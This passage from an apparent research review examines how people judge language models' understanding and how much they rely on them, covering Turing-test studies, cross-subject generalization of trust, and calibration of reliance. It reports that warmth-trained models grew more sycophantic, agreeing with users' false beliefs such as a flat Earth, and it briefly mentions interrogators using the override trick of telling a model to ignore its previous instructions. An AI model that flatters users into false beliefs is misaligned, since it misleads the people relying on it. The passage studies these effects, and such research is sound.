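Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, possibly because such patients also give unresponsive answers. Later programs used age as an excuse, since few people expect a child to know much. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 Loebner winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old boy, convinced 33% of the judges in a 2014 test.

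Some judges took Cynthia Clay, the person who discussed Shakespeare, for a computer. Shieber reports that three judges did so, but the competition's organiser, Robert Epstein, counted only two. At least one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Clay's answers were good evidence that she understood the subject, but they made her seem less human. Because the judges knew that at least two of the eight speakers were people, anyone who followed the instructions and took Clay for a computer had to take at least one program for a person.

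The subject of a conversation can hide a lack of understanding or expose it, but the competition also shows that it is hard to tell from the subject alone how much a conversation demands. Shieber distinguishes a domain, such as finance, from a task, such as withdrawing money from an account, and limiting the domain does not limit the task. One judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and she replied, "His brooding." The question was arguably still about Shakespeare, but answering it required some knowledge of American politics. If researchers compare small talk with conversations about Shakespeare, any difference in how much understanding people attribute to a language model could come from the questions they ask rather than the subject.

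### Small talk in a modern Turing test

Language models can now pass as human without a restricted topic. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report experiments first released in 2025. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform, played just over 1,000 games.

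The researchers gave some models only some background information and the goal of convincing the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included a version of ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak program. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the program as the human. A program indistinguishable from a person would score 50%.

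| Program | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | not tested |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than the real people it competed against. Without the persona, it won only half as often. Like ELIZA's role as a therapist, the persona may have made some weak replies seem natural, since people don't expect long or knowledgeable answers from a shy teenager. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because a program had to seem more human than a real person to win a game. They also suggest that people might have done as well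 as the model if given the same instructions.

The interrogators could ask about anything. They made small talk in 61% of games, for example by asking about the other party's day or job, and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%.

Interrogators were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen note that models are trained on a lot of text about experiences such as being in love, which may make those experiences easy to imitate. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for disrupting a model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with.

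Shared local knowledge did not let judges reliably tell the model from a person. The undergraduates could ask about lunch spots on campus, and they were somewhat more accurate than the online participants, but they still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over their fellow students in 69% of games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but in its 36 games, judges' final answers were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% of the time, and undecided in the rest.

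### Seeming human and seeming to understand

An interrogator can judge a program to be human without thinking it understands anything. Some of Jones and Bergen's participants chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." This person may have thought ELIZA understood very little.

Conversely, a person can seem like a machine by knowing too much about one subject. The judge who took Clay for a computer in 1991 presumably thought that the computer knew a lot about Shakespeare. By 2025, ignorance had become a useful sign of being human. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators were especially accurate when they identified someone as human because the person lacked knowledge. One explained that the other party "didn't know something that any AI should know."

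In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the Turing test is "increasingly" a measure of humanlikeness, and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would. Jones and Bergen add that the test measures how well a program matches what interrogators expect of people, or differs from what they expect of AI. These expectations can change quickly as people get used to chatbots.

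Most chatbot users already know that they are talking to a machine, so they don't have to work out whether it is human. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to remove a wine stain can think that it understands stains without thinking that it is human. To find out if small talk changes whether people think a model understands, researchers would have to tell them that they are talking to a model and then ask what they think it understands.

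### Simulated users in ordinary conversations

There is little direct evidence of how everyday subjects affect people's judgments of whether a model understands. In the Turing tests, interrogators chose what to talk about and judged who was human. A direct test would assign some people to small talk and others to technical or personal problems, keep the style of the replies constant, and ask how well the model understood. Neither the Turing tests nor the month-long experiments on emotional conversation did this.

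*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared conversation subjects more directly, but language models played both the user and the assistant. It used more than 20,000 short conversations based on 100 scenarios, half of them "ordinary use" and half "personal guidance". Ordinary use included technical help, so it was broader than the everyday domain.

The researchers measured how often users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind. They first wrote coding rules with two trained people. Under these rules, "What do you think?" counts because it credits the assistant with a judgement, and "I haven't told anyone this" counts because it treats the assistant as a listener. A request for information, such as "Do you know a good tutorial for loops?", does not count, and neither does "thank you".

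A language model then applied the rules to a sample of conversations, seeing only one message and the message before it each time. A smaller, cheaper program was trained on those labels and labelled the rest. The two people agreed closely with each other on a final set of 30 user messages, and the automated labels agreed with theirs fairly well. But this was a small check for a measure applied to more than 100,000 user messages, and only six or seven of the 30 attributed a mind to the assistant. The smaller program found four of the six that both people had marked.

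On average, simulated users attributed a mind to the assistant in about 34% of their messages. The share was 0.8 percentage points lower in personal guidance than in ordinary use, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 points lower to 4.2 points higher. Yan and colleagues used a standard test based on the 90% interval, which ran from 5.0 points lower to 3.4 points higher. This was only just narrow enough for them to conclude that any difference was within five points, and they could not conclude that it was within three.

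The assistants' messages were 17 percentage points more likely to describe the user's thoughts or feelings, as in "It sounds like you have a great plan", when the conversation was about personal guidance. The simulated users did not treat the assistant as a mind any more often in response.

Equal totals could include different kinds of attribution. "Do you think I should learn the basics again?" and "You understand why this hurts me" each count once, although the first credits the assistant with judgement and the second with personal understanding. Requests for the assistant's opinion appeared in at least 40% of the messages that counted, and asking "What do you think?" may be mostly a habit of speech. The averages also combined quite different subjects. Within the scenarios, the share ranged from 29% for technical help to 40% for self-expression, though this difference could be due to chance.

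These results are only hypotheses about people, because language models played the users. The models were told to behave like "an ordinary person chatting with an AI assistant", but one attributed a mind to the assistant in 18% of its messages and another in 53%. Telling the simulated user to be anxious about abandonment raised the share by 24 percentage points with one model and by less than two with another. No conversation lasted more than ten exchanges, and all the scenarios came from a collection designed to test whether assistants encourage intimacy or dependence.

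Simulated users may also be less sensitive to the assistant than people are. Instructing the assistant to flatter and agree with simulated users changed their attributions by only about one point, whereas a relationship-seeking style clearly made people feel better understood in Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies varied style differently and measured different things. But Yan and colleagues cite a parallel study of simulated and real users in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the real ones. If simulated users also underreact to the subject of a conversation, real people's attributions could differ far more between conversations about a recipe and a bereavement than these results suggest. Researchers could test this by applying the same coding rules to real users' messages and asking those users what they thought the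 assistant understood.

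## Inferring ability in one subject from answers in another

Users rarely ask a model about only one subject. Someone who gets a good recipe from a chatbot may later ask it about her tenancy and then about her father's death. Each time, she has to guess how good the reply will be, mostly from what the model wrote about other subjects. People make similar guesses about one another. In one experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, nearly half of the participants tended to trust computer experts more on economics.

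### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure these guesses. They write b(x | f) for a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. The person then sees the model's answer to a different question, x′. The human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), gives her belief about x after she has seen that answer. The change in her belief is the difference between the two:

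Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose a person gives a model a 50% chance of answering a question about metabolism, then sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers the chance to 35%. The change is −0.15. If the person had stayed at 50%, the change would be zero, meaning they treated the chemistry answer as irrelevant to metabolism.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements in an online survey. For each pair of questions, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. The 16,347 questions covered 79 tasks, such as college chemistry or recommending films. They came from two collections that researchers use to test language models, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other containing problems chosen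 to be difficult for models.

In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most answers did not change people's beliefs. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and showed those pairs more often. The full collection therefore contains far more belief-changing pairs than a random sample would, so it cannot be used to estimate how often people generalize in ordinary use.

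BERT's predictions suggest which subjects people link. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change expectations about basic arithmetic. Difficulty mattered too. A right answer to an easy question about colour had little effect on expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A simpler method, which used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task, was correct 69% of the time. People therefore seem to respond to the content of the questions as well as to the subject.

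### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what such an inference depends on. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that a model can do task B, explaining a lease. It has just answered a question about income tax, task A. She thinks a model that can explain leases has a 90% chance of getting the tax question right, and a model that cannot has a 30% chance. The answer turns out to be right, so her new belief should be:

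(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

In a hypothetical group of 100 such models, 60 can explain leases, and 54 of those get the tax question right. The other 40 can't explain leases, but 12 of them also get the tax question right. So of the 66 models that answer correctly, 54 can explain leases, or about 82%.

If the answer had been wrong, her belief should have dropped to about 18%. A wrong answer would change her belief more than a right one (by 42 points rather than 22) because she expected a right one. This may help explain why BERT predicted that Vafa and colleagues' participants would change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

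The inference depends entirely on the gap between 90% and 30%. If success on tax questions is unrelated to explaining leases, a model that cannot explain leases is as likely to get the tax question right as one that can. The two percentages are then equal, and her belief should stay at 60%. Assuming a link that does not exist has made her 22 points too confident, even though she reasoned correctly from that assumption.

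### When a more capable model does worse

On a fixed set of questions, a model that can answer everything another model can, plus more, never scores lower. But users choose their own questions. Vafa and colleagues write h(x | f) for the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model's performance in use is the sum of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)) over all questions. A more capable model gets more answers right, but it may also lead the user to ask questions she wouldn't have trusted a weaker model to answer.

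Their example has two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who correctly works out the first model's limits asks it only about arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If she then asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

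She may be no worse off, because the second model also gave her correct answers that the first could not. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If she is checking homework against an answer key, she probably still prefers the second model, but not if she is calculating the load on a balcony.

Vafa and colleagues tried to measure this harm when they compared eight real models. A model scores higher when people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about the ones it gets wrong. Wrong answers count for more when users require more confidence before relying on the model. The table gives the scores of three models (higher is better).

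| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable model, did best of all eight when users required only 50% confidence and worst when they required 99%. This reversal is weak evidence because the beliefs in this comparison are BERT's predictions, not people's actual answers, and the gap at 99% is tiny. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on doubt about wrong answers. All three models did badly at that level mainly because predicted confidence in the questions they got wrong averaged a little over 60%.

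Some cases from the survey itself are more convincing. Participants who saw Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would solve an arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. Others saw it correctly answer a question about the philosopher David Hume's account of morality and became more confident that it could tell which of two actions was clearly wrong, but it could not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar pattern, which researchers call "potemkin understanding". A model may define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one, while a person who can give the definition can usually recognise examples easily.

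### Carrying expectations from task to task

Most users have more evidence than a single answer from an unnamed model. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US adults use what appeared to be one AI system to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task and the tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the system's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

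Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. Those who ended one task believing the AI was ten points more accurate began the next with a belief about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. Within each task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. They also let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, so a poor impression of its grammar could make them less willing to accept its travel plan.

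Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would have judged the system afresh on each task, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. Participants used the same system throughout, and anyone who believes that a system good at one thing is usually good at others should carry over some of their opinion. The experiment showed that people do this even when the system's accuracy changes sharply between tasks.

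This appears to conflict with the pilot survey, in which most answers did not affect beliefs about other questions. The most likely explanation is the difference in the amount of evidence. One right answer about a sitcom is little evidence of ability in arithmetic, but over ten rounds with the same assistant, a user can form a general impression of it and apply that impression to the next task.

### Judging a machine by human difficulty

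People's assumptions about which abilities go together presumably come mostly from experience with other people, and they fit people better than they fit models. In a small follow-up, Vafa and colleagues showed participants answers to chemistry and logic questions without saying whether a person or a model had given them. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person.

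Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a specific reason. People assume that whatever is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI, which the researchers call human projection. In their model, a person imagines the AI as having a single level of ability in a subject, and each problem as having a level of difficulty. A success on a hard problem is then strong evidence of high ability, and a failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. The difficulty she imagines a problem has for the AI is a weighted average:

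perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who does not project at all, to 1, for someone who judges the AI entirely by human standards.

To test this, they gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82% right, and it was no more likely to fail on the problems people found hard than on the easy ones. Then 911 participants predicted its performance. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems but only about 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy ones and underestimated it on the hard ones. Another 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and their predictions fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. People therefore projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, but either they did so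 only partly or they started with a higher opinion of its mathematical ability.

Participants also revised their beliefs as the model predicts. Their expectations rose more after they saw ChatGPT solve a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more after they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one. The effect was weaker for failures than for successes.

Another experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed its answers out like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15%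 when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that a humanlike appearance encourages people to rank a machine on a single human scale.

All of this concerned mathematics, and ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment in a less technical subject, with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that people have checked. When it picks the wrong one, the parent gets a sound answer to a different question.

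The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless, but the useless answers differed between groups. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One useless reply explains where in the car to install the seat, and another discusses brands of baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of reply equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was more likely to make the first kind of mistake.

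Among participants who saw the stranger mistakes, estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further than among those who saw the more reasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. When they could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% used it in the following three weeks, compared with 3.3% of the other group. Those percentages represent roughly six and fifteen people, so the difference in actual use is less certain than the difference in trust.

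The field experiment tested how human the mistakes looked, not how difficult the questions were, and every exchange was about parenting. But it does show that people infer a general lack of ability from an odd mistake. A person who confused car seats with baby food would seem seriously confused, but Dewey made that mistake because two pieces of text had similar scores, and most of its other answers were good.

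### From fluent language to general thought

A language model writes fluently and coherently about almost everything, and users can see this even in subjects where they cannot tell whether it is right. People need knowledge and reasoning to write coherently about a topic, so users may infer that the model has both in almost every subject.

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe a "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes writing "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", even though "bedroom" is singular and closer to the verb. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping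 track of a situation and working out what other people think.

Their main evidence that language and thought can exist separately comes from studies of the human brain. In scanning studies, a network of brain areas responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or think about another person's state of mind. People with global aphasia have lost almost all language, usually after a stroke, but can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations.

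Aphasia shows that thought can survive without language, but it is weaker evidence for language without thought, which is what the fallacy concerns. The best evidence for that in the paper comes from the models. GPT-2, released in 2019, could write "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but means very little. The brain evidence is also disputed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite critics who think it relies too heavily on one kind of scan, and others who doubt that the two abilities can be separated at all.

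Hanna and colleagues looked for the same division inside five language models. For each of ten tasks, half formal and half functional, they identified a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task with the rest disabled. As the theory predicts, circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single language network like the brain's. Still, a circuit for one formal task did other formal tasks better than it did functional ones. The division seems to exist in the models in some form, though less clearly than Mahowald and colleagues describe it in people.

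Their verdict that models had nearly mastered English but remained patchy at reasoning describes the systems of 2023 and early 2024. Later models reason much better, but their fluency is still not a good reason to infer that they understand a particular subject. Fluency was a better guide when weak programs wrote badly. If a model writes equally well about subjects it has and has not mastered, fluency is just as likely either way, and, as in the lease example, a belief of 60% should stay at 60%.

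The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model can only produce fluent text. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) advises asking which specific tasks a system can do reliably, and warns against both dismissing its abilities as parroting and treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires.

### Whether comfort leads to trust in facts

A user who finds that a model writes perceptively about her grief might then be readier to believe what it tells her about inheritance tax, but none of these experiments tests that. Vafa and colleagues' questions and Biswas and colleagues' three tasks all had single correct answers. The parents judging Dewey read other people's exchanges and did not discuss their own troubles.

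Indirect evidence suggests that an emotional conversation could either raise or lower users' trust in an assistant's factual answers. If users form a general impression of an assistant, as they did when moving from grammar to travel, a good conversation about grief could make them trust its factual answers more. But Colombatto and colleagues found that people who credited ChatGPT with more capacity to feel were slightly less likely to take its factual advice, so the same conversation might also lower trust by making the assistant seem more able to feel.

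Participants in the experiment with three tasks also learned after every round whether the AI had been right, whereas a user who has talked to a model about grief knows only whether the reply suited her. She would carry over to the tax question a feeling of having been understood, which is not evidence of whether the model knows the tax rules.

A direct test would randomly assign people to discuss either a personal trouble or a neutral subject with the same model, which would be equally warm in both cases. Everyone would then see the same factual questions with the same mixture of right and wrong answers. If feeling comforted by a model makes people trust it more on facts, those who had discussed a personal trouble would accept more of the answers, including the wrong ones.

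### Uneven performance in 2026

Whether it is reasonable to generalize from one subject to another depends on how closely models' abilities in different subjects are related. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects, from undergraduate law to graduate-level science. It also calls their abilities "jagged", because the same systems fail at some basic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in the wording or format of a request can turn success into failure in ways that users find hard to predict, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well.

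A model that outscores others in mathematics will usually outscore them in other subjects too. The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks, the standard tests for models, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number for each model comes close to reproducing that model's results on 39 benchmarks.

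Part of this agreement only reflects when the models were released. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. The agreement may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one general factor accounted for 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. The later group contained four models, too few to establish a trend.

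More importantly, these correlations compare different models, while a user is usually comparing subjects within one model. Suppose one model gets 95% of mathematics questions and 60% of legal questions right, a second gets 90% and 50%, and a third gets 85% and 40%. The models rank in the same order in both subjects. But someone who saw the first model's mathematics answers and expected the same accuracy in law would overestimate it by 35 percentage points.

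Users can therefore generalize fairly safely across subjects when choosing between models. If one model clearly does better than another on questions a user can check, she has some reason to prefer it for questions she cannot. It is much less safe to conclude from a good proof that a particular legal answer is right. She may be justified in expecting a good answer to a question like those in a law exam, but that is because leading models do well on law exams, and the proof adds little further evidence.

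Generalizing is least reasonable when the new task is of a different kind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a simulated business that models had to run over a long period. Although the individual decisions were simple, every model tested in 2025 had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. The same paper cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, even as AI systems improve rapidly at software, so a chatbot's ability to explain how to load a dishwasher is no evidence that a robot can load one.

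Understanding a subject is also a different kind of ability from understanding a person's situation. When the statistics student got a correct definition of a p-value, he learned something about the model's knowledge of statistics, but nothing about whether it had grasped that he could lose his scholarship. He would have to judge that from what it wrote about his situation, just as a user who wants to know whether a model is reliable on leases learns most by asking it several questions about leases.

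## Matching reliance to accuracy in each subject

A user who has learned that a model is good at algebra still has to decide how much to rely on it for law. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Each can be measured, for example, as the percentage of all answers on which a group of users makes that mistake. The same users can over-rely on a model in one subject and under-rely on it in another.

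### A worked example

Suppose users rely on 60% of a model's algebra answers and 50% of its law answers, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues found for moderately confident wording. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time in algebra and 80% of the time in law. The accuracy figures are invented. If users are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, they accept a wrong answer in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of algebra cases and pass up a right answer in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of law cases.

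| Outcome | Algebra | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a right answer | 36% | 40% |
| Accept a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 24% | 10% |
| Pass up a right answer (under-reliance) | 24% | 40% |
| Pass up a wrong answer | 16% | 10% |

A researcher who averaged the two subjects would find that users rely on 55% of answers and that the model is right 70% of the time, and she might conclude that users should trust it more. More trust would help in law, but in algebra it would also lead them to accept more wrong answers. An overall trust rating is even less informative, because someone who gives the model four out of seven may think highly of its algebra and poorly of its law.

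Users can rely on a model at a rate that matches its accuracy and still fail to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In algebra, users accept 60% of the model's answers, and 60% of its answers are right. But they make a mistake in 48% of cases, by either accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

The best remedy therefore depends on the subject. If users relied on 80% of the law answers but still couldn't tell right ones from wrong ones, they would pass up a right answer in 16% of cases instead of 40% and accept a wrong one in 16% instead of 10%. In total, their mistakes would fall from 50% of cases to 32%. Raising reliance to 80% in algebra would only reduce mistakes from 48% to 44%. Algebra users would gain more from checking individual answers, for example by substituting a solution back into the equation.

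Whether to check an answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If looking up an answer always reveals a mistake, checking 100 algebra answers would catch 40 mistakes, and checking 100 law answers would catch 20. Checking every answer is therefore worthwhile in algebra if a mistake is worse than doing two and a half checks, and in law if it is worse than doing five. A tenant who gives the wrong notice period could lose a month's rent, so she should probably check the model's answer even though it is usually right about law.

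### Separating reliance from agreement

A user can agree with a model without relying on it, since she may have already believed its answer. Many researchers therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's advice, as in the country study. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures based on this approach. The switch fraction is how often people change their initial answer to match the advice. The weight of advice is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. Someone who guesses that a repair will cost £100, sees a model's estimate of £200 and settles on £150 has moved halfway.

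Neither measure shows whether changing was a good idea. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, describes two that do. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch after receiving right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with a right answer keep it after receiving wrong advice. Suppose a student switches in 15 of 20 cases where she is wrong and the advice is right, but keeps her answer in only 4 of 10 cases where she is right and the advice is wrong. She benefits from good advice, but bad advice also misleads her easily.

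Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so researchers may be more likely to notice when users trust a model too much than when they trust it too little. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, and a lawyer's mistakes in using a model for law could be quite different from theirs.

### What changes reliance when accuracy stays the same

In the follow-up to the experiment with companion, tool and machine videos, Chen and colleagues had 604 participants answer eight two-choice factual questions after reading replies from a fictional system called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the average varied by only about two percentage points between the groups.

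Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its replies contradicted themselves. For example, one reply contained the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the authorities had completely banned diving there. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones. But they agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants may have already held the mistaken beliefs. The researchers did not ask for their answers before showing them Theta's, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from relying on Theta.

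People who had watched the machine video were the most wary of contradictions, agreeing with 57% of the contradictory replies. Half of those replies gave the right answer, so wariness alone would not have made participants more accurate in this experiment. It might help in ordinary use if models contradict themselves more often when they are wrong.

The length of a model's explanation also affects people's confidence in its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read explanations from three language models and estimate the probability that each answer was right. In one set of experiments, they varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat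 sure".

The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often participants rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would score 50%, and the evidence favoured no real difference between the two conditions. A long reply about a lease could therefore make a tenant rely on it more without helping her notice a mistake.

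Friendliness has a smaller effect. In an experiment with 50 people, Zhou and colleagues compared two AI agents that gave the same replies, except that one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" On average, a greeting raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points, although it made the agent seem much warmer. Reliance also differed by about 30% between people who thought the greeting agent more competent and those who thought it less competent, but this is a correlation and does not show that greetings raise reliance by that much.

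People also interpret expressions of confidence by comparing them with what the agent usually writes. In another experiment, 50 new participants answered geography questions with two agents. Both agents sometimes used moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other unsure. Participants relied on the moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more when they came from the agent that usually sounded unsure.

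These participants rated the unsure agent less competent than the confident one (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), and only 40% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent. Yet when both agents used the same phrase, participants relied on it more when it came from the unsure agent. If a model hedges often in law and rarely in algebra, users might similarly rely more on "I'm pretty sure" in law. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and users might treat one assistant discussing two subjects differently from two separate agents.

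### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to write warmly can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used a language model to make more than 3,600 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals.

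The warm models' errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia, while their scores in school mathematics barely changed. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in errors between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, such as that the Earth is flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not study users. But if users accept 60% of answers regardless of correctness, as in the worked example, 7.4 more wrong answers in every hundred would lead them to accept about 4.4 more wrong answers. The real number could be higher, because warmth may also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Both chatbots gave the same information, but people agreed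 with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

Researchers disagree about whether warmth caused the models' errors. Training a model on new material can damage abilities it already had, whatever the tone. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. But Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained other models on conversations from the same collection with the original replies unchanged. One model's score in school mathematics fell from 39% to 25%, while a version trained on warm replies scored 41%. They concluded that the root cause was the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth.

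The two teams used different controls. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their three models were much smaller than the ones in the cold experiment, which may have made them more likely to lose accuracy. Their results show that training can reduce accuracy without changing tone, but this does not explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more mistakes than cold models trained on the same conversations. Warmth probably contributed to those extra mistakes, though it need not do so in every model.

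Just telling a model to be warm also had mixed effects. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction halved a Llama model's medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason. Developers therefore need to test a change in tone separately in each subject.

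### Remedies and their costs

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. In the worked example, knowing more about how reliable the model is would help users in law, while considering the evidence would help them more in algebra.

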